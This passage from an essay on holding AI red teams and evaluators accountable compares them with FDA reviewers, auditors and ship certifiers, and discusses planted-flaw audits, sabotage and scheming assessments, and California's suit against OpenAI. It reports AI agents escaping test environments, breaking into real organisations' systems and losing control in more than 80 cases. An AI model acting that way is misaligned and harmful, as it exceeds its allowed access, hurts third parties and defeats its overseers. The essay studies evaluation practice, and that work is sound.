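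Tracking what happened to serious findings is more useful than counting stopped launches. Suppose two companies each had ten serious findings last year and stopped no launches. At the first, engineers fixed all ten flaws before the launch meetings. At the second, managers downgraded six findings and overrode the other four. The testers had influence only at the first company, but a count of stopped launches would be zero for both.

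### The records for GPT-4o

The public accounts of GPT-4o answer some of these questions:

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the testers have? | One week for the catastrophic-risk tests | The time allowed in the first plan |
| How long did the decision-makers have? | The advisory group had limited time | The dates of the report, the advice and the decision |
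| Did a challenge change anything? | Employees complained, and OpenAI kept to its May launch | Whether testers had asked for the delay to the multimedia features |
| Did anyone override advice? | OpenAI denies cutting corners | The advisory group's recommendation and the leaders' reply |
| Did anyone downgrade a finding? | The accounts mention no downgrade | The first and final ratings |
| Had OpenAI rehearsed a stop? | It rehearsed the tests and had a fallback plan | Whether anyone had practised switching to the earlier version |
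| Did the testers have the final version? | They planned to start as soon as they received the model | Whether engineers changed it after the tests |

The public answers support the complaint about time, which OpenAI's representative largely accepted, but they do not show that anyone ignored a warning. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. If it did, the leaders had nothing to override, and we can infer little from the hurried week about what OpenAI would have done with a bad result.

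Most of the missing answers are dates or short documents. Transluce could request similar information about newer models in its planned follow-up, and members of Congress can ask too. In a letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches by OpenAI's agents, and requested any committee recommendations that the company had rejected or not carried out (Blumenthal, 2026). A list of rejected recommendations would be more informative than the committee's two known requests for a delay, because it would show what happened when the committee and the executives disagreed.

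After GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing. It could show that it has kept this promise by publishing the date testers received the final version of each later model and the date OpenAI's leaders approved its launch.

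## Holding testers to account for missed flaws and needless delays

A tester who expects blame only for missed flaws has a good reason to hold every release. Suppose the developer in the example releases its model on the announced date after a clean report, and a month later criminals find a bypass and use it to rob people. The victims can be identified, and everyone asks how the red team missed the flaw. If the red team instead holds a sound model for two weeks, some customers go without a useful product, but none of them knows what it would have done for them, so nobody complains on their behalf.

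### Evidence of caution at the FDA

Much of the research on this imbalance concerns the FDA. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives an example of each kind of error. The FDA approved the arthritis drug Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial in which it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist linked it to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. The agency was slow to approve heart drugs called beta-blockers, and one critic estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year.

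The epidemiologist could start with patients who had taken Vioxx, but the critic had to estimate how many people would have lived if their doctors had been able to prescribe something else. Carpenter and Ting knew of nobody who had confirmed or refuted his figure. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* puts the death toll of a three-year delay at about 30,000. The critic's rate gives the same total over three years, so this is probably the same estimate.

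Pandolfi also quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug. Hearings that criticised its approvals were too frequent to count. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* retells a story from Henry Miller, a former FDA employee, whose supervisor agreed that the data on a drug were compelling but refused to sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". This is one anecdote, repeated by critics of the FDA, but it clearly describes the motive for delay.

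A cautious gatekeeper can be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. The usual statistical standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm to patients from wrong approvals and wrong rejections. It was 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it in an advanced form, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer, so the usual standard was too strict for the first and too lax for the second.

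Those figures depend on estimates of how much harm each disease does, and on a pessimistic assumption that every ineffective drug has side effects. Still, the calculation shows how a single standard can be too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others. A red team would have the same problem if it applied one threshold to both an urgent security fix and the publication of model weights.

### Evidence of pressure to approve

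People complain about delays when they are expecting a decision on a known date. Congress has set deadlines for FDA reviews since 1992. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports on a study in which 14 per cent of 97 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 others.

Daniel Carpenter, who led the research, thinks reviewers fear for the agency's reputation. As a deadline approaches, investors, financial analysts and patients' groups start to weigh in, he told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* (2008). He also said that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could quadruple the size of the error, or worse.

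*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and linked approvals made just before them to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Reviewers may also take longest over the drugs that worry them most, so the drugs themselves could explain some of the difference. Carpenter himself said that nobody could point to a single drug and show that two more months would have helped.

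An AI company's red team probably feels more of this pressure than the FDA does. The product team and the sales staff notice every day of delay and know who caused it, while many of the people a miss would harm are strangers. Some testers may fear blame for a miss while others fear their colleagues' reaction to a delay, and the same tester may feel either fear at different times. A company that wants good judgement from its testers therefore has to examine both missed flaws and needless delays.

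### Why results are a poor guide to skill

A skilled red team will still miss flaws. If it catches 70 per cent of serious flaws and tests five systems with one serious flaw each, the chance that it misses at least one is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). If it catches 90 per cent, the chance is still 41 per cent. A company that replaces its testers after their first miss will mostly be replacing competent people, and their successors will learn to flag even minor problems.

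Bad testers can look good for just as long. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, as in the earlier calculation, a company that launches five models a year would have no seriously flawed models in 59 per cent of years. In those years, a red team that did no work would miss no serious flaws. Some missed flaws also go unnoticed because no attacker finds them.

Individual holds are no easier to judge by their outcomes. In that calculation, 72 per cent of the red team's alarms were false, yet the company was right to act on all of them. If a manager marks a tester down for each false alarm, the tester will soon stop reporting doubtful cases.

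A red team's record also depends on what the engineers submit. Carpenter and Ting model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and decides whether to apply for approval. The regulator can deter the company from submitting its worst products but often can't screen out those just below the standard. A red team's misses may likewise be mostly borderline flaws, and its record may improve because the engineers have become more careful. Testers who can choose their work could also improve their record by avoiding difficult cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare a badly designed review to one that rewards a surgeon for keeping his death rate down by refusing the sick.

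### Planted flaws

A company can measure testers' skill by planting flaws for them to find. Someone outside the red team weakens a safeguard in a copy of the model, or trains a copy to misbehave in a particular way, and records the change. The testers receive both altered and ordinary copies without being told which are which. Afterwards the company deletes the altered copies so that nobody can launch one by mistake.

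Suppose the testers find 28 of 40 planted flaws, or 70 per cent. Their true rate could still be a good deal higher or lower:

| Planted flaws found | Share found | 95 per cent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 112 of 160 | 70% | 63% to 77% |

Forty planted flaws are enough to distinguish a good team from a very poor one, but too few to distinguish a team that finds 65 per cent of flaws from one that finds 75 per cent. The copies without planted flaws give an estimate of the false-alarm rate. Each alarm about one of these copies needs checking before it is counted as false, because the testers may have found a real, unplanted flaw.

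Planted flaws are often too easy to find. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discusses experiments in which auditors looked for faults deliberately trained into models. METR was not surprised that the auditors succeeded, because the misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The experiments did little to show whether Anthropic would catch something rarer or more subtle. A company can reduce this problem by copying flaws from real incidents and scoring the hard ones separately.

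### A second team on the same system

A second team can estimate how many flaws both teams have missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws in a product, and the second team, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the flaws the first team found. If it has also found half of all the flaws, the product has about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

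The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for anyone to find, because both teams will miss them. It also requires that neither team see the other's list. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic's own stress-testing team was reviewing it too, and METR received a draft of the internal review near the start. The draft probably helped METR write a better review, but agreement between the two teams would be weaker evidence than agreement between teams working independently.

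### Scoring forecasts

Testers can also state their confidence as a number, which a company can later check against what happened. They must choose a question that will have an answer even if the launch never happens, such as "Will the second team confirm the finding by Friday?" "Will this flaw cause serious harm?" is unsuitable because the engineers may fix the flaw.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). A lower score is better. If the true chance is *p* and the tester's forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. A tester who wants a good score should therefore report the probability he believes is correct.

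In the earlier calculation, a second team confirmed about 32 per cent of the red team's alarms. A tester who says "90 per cent" after every alarm can expect a score of 0.55, while one who says "32 per cent" can expect 0.22, and lower is better. Scoring therefore gives an overcautious tester a reason not to exaggerate, which plain advice did not.

But the scores are reliable only over many forecasts. Somebody who knows nothing and always says "50 per cent" gets 0.25, and over 20 alarms would still beat the accurate tester about one time in six. A red team that calls two holds a year should therefore also forecast smaller matters, such as whether a new filter will stop 95 of the next 100 attacks. METR recommended that Anthropic predict its models' performance in advance, partly because this would reveal surprises.

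### Reviewing a hold after it ends

With so few holds, a company will learn most by examining each one. The review should establish what the testers knew when they called the hold, whether the flaw was real, what the engineers fixed and how the time was spent. In the example where the hold was upheld, a reviewer would conclude that the hold was right but that the red team had lost most of a day by first testing the model without one of its filters. A checklist would prevent that mistake.

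Rosenbacke and colleagues want such a review to judge the decision rather than the outcome. Reviewers would check whether people disclosed the evidence and stated their uncertainty, whether somebody answered the warning in writing, and whether the critic faced retaliation. They add that an explanation counts as accountability only if it can have consequences, such as a correction or a penalty.

A simple way to record what testers achieved is to compare the number of problems listed in successive versions of their review. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report, and the published one listed three and nine. METR had also asked for more detail about Anthropic's claim that it had put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning during training. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and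 revised the report. Testers could inflate the count by listing trivial complaints, so whoever assesses them should read the problems as well as count them.

A company that reviews only holds and disasters will scrutinize its testers more for acting than for staying silent. It should also review a few ordinary launches, chosen at random, and ask what the red team looked for and didn't find.

### When checkers end up in court

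Lawsuits against testers are nearly always about something they missed, because a miss leaves somebody with a loss to claim for. In 2013 Affinity Gaming, a Las Vegas casino company, hired the security firm Trustwave to investigate a theft of customers' card details. Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach. Affinity said that a test by Ernst & Young the next year found suspicious activity, and that another investigator then found the attackers had still been active. Affinity sued in December 2015, alleging breach of contract and fraud, among other things. Trustwave disputed the claims, and the case produced no verdict on the quality of its work.

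Among other things, Affinity complained that Trustwave had examined only a small part of its systems and then declared the problem solved. Trustwave's report would have been harder to attack if it had listed the systems examined, and the same is true of a red team's report that finds no flaws.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women. It hid the silicone from inspectors from TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that had approved its quality system under EU rules. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may break the rules. Germany's highest civil court rejected a woman's claim against TÜV that year, but the Paris court of appeal found TÜV negligent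 in 2021.

Ship classification societies, which inspect ships and certify them as fit to sail, have also had mixed results. In 1986 a society's surveyor found cracks in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship anchored off Puerto Rico, and called for permanent repairs. After the shipowners objected, the surveyor accepted temporary repairs. The ship sank days later with cargo worth about $6 million. In 1995 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because fear of lawsuits might make societies unwilling to inspect the ships that most needed it.

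French courts were stricter after the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999. They convicted RINA, the Italian classification society that had certified the ship, of causing pollution, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. That year, an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the society that had certified another tanker, the *Prestige*, because Spain had not shown recklessness.

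Financial auditors are liable mainly to their clients. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against making them liable to outsiders "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The House of Lords similarly refused in 1990 to let a company sue the auditors whose figures it had relied on in a takeover. Clients have had more success suing auditors. In 2018 an American judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million for failing to detect a fraud at Colonial Bank. PwC later settled for $335 million with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which had taken over the failed bank.

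These cases come from different countries and bodies of law, so they don't establish a single rule. But courts seldom held a checker liable for a miss alone. They asked whom the checker owed a duty to, and often whether it had ignored warning signs. The House of Lords' worry about frightened inspectors applies strongly to AI evaluators, some of which are small non-profits that take no fee. If one bad miss could bankrupt them, they would avoid the most dangerous models. Holding them liable for dishonest or reckless work, but not for honest misses, would give them a reason to be careful without driving them away.

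### How responsibility grows with power

| Power | What the testers answer for |
|---|---|
| Advice | Whether the report was honest, clear and on time, and covered what they said it covered |
| Temporary hold | The same, and whether they had good grounds to call the hold and worked quickly during it |
| Veto | The same, and every launch they forbid or allow |

An adviser who reports a flaw clearly has done the job, even if the chief executive launches the model and people are hurt, because the chief executive is responsible for the launch. If the adviser mentions the flaw only on page 40 of a report and the chief executive misses it, the adviser shares some of the blame, because the chief executive made the decision without knowing about the flaw.

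A tester with a veto can't defend himself by saying he only gave advice. If he doesn't use the veto, he has agreed to the launch, and the victims may fairly ask him why. The surveyor on the *Nicholas H* was in this uncomfortable position. He called for permanent repairs, but because the owners needed his approval, he had to stand firm or give in, and he gave in. If he had only been able to advise, his call would have stood as a correct warning that the owners had ignored. A red team that asks for a veto should also expect to answer for delays, including those that keep a useful product from people who need it.

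Testers' responsibility also depends on the staff and time they are given. An official who cuts their staff, as Pete Hegseth did at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 2025, shares the blame for what the remaining staff miss. When two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement than people. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, considers the study incomplete. That criticism is fair, but the researchers disclosed the weakness, and OpenAI controlled the schedule.

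Testers can also decline to reach a conclusion, as auditors do when a client's records are too poor. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Declining protects an evaluator from defending a verdict it could not support, but it helps readers only if the evaluator explains why it declined.

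### What contracts and laws offer AI evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The contracts require assessors to keep their results and anything they learn from OpenAI confidential, and to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. OpenAI says payment never depends on the findings.

The excerpts don't cover who is liable if an assessor misses a flaw, but the terms make it hard for an assessor to defend its reputation. If people blame it for a disaster, it can't publish a report in which it had warned OpenAI unless the company agrees or the information has become free to use. The terms allow disclosures that a court orders, so it could probably defend itself in a lawsuit.

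Tests can also cause harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its evaluation records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. ITPro attributes the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the testing firm Irregular. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had gone beyond the scope of one of the institute's tests, though inside a simulated network. OpenAI has called on evaluators to set clearer conditions for stopping a test and to report incidents sooner.

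An evaluator has more control over its test environment than over whether it finds a subtle flaw, so strict liability is easier to justify for a careless setup than for a missed flaw. If the developer supplies the environment or the settings, the contract should state who must check them.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act specifies when an outside evaluator is liable for missing a flaw, which leaves the question to contracts and ordinary negligence law. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report serious dangers, but outside evaluators are not employees. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice* promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, though a company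 can still sue the researchers.

None of these protections covers needless delay. An employee who mistakenly holds a launch depends on the company's own rules, such as the sample rule against penalizing honest mistakes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest legal case so far over AI testing is against a developer, OpenAI. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also accuses the company of misleading consumers and the public, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*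 (2026).

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a whole community. He relies on OpenAI's own disclosure to his office that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases. These were not 80 separate cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on any of the claims.

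In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replies that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also points to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. His response has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. But a common failure can still be negligent, and OpenAI's responders noticed suspicious activity weeks before the attack and let the evaluation continue.

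The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but the order and the loss of profits are likely to matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

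The named defendants are OpenAI's business corporation and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board committee can halt a release. No evaluator is named, though the complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device that lets the state add people or companies later. Bonta may have named the foundation only because it controls the corporation. But if the case goes to trial, the committee's members could have to explain what they knew about the tests and why they did not step in. People with only the power to advise could answer that question by producing their report.

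The suit could change how testers report problems. A dated, written warning protects the person who sent it, but the state can use it to show that the company knew of a danger. A company that fears this may encourage its staff to raise problems by telephone. Testers should resist, because without a record it is very hard to tell after an accident whether a tester gave a warning or missed the flaw.
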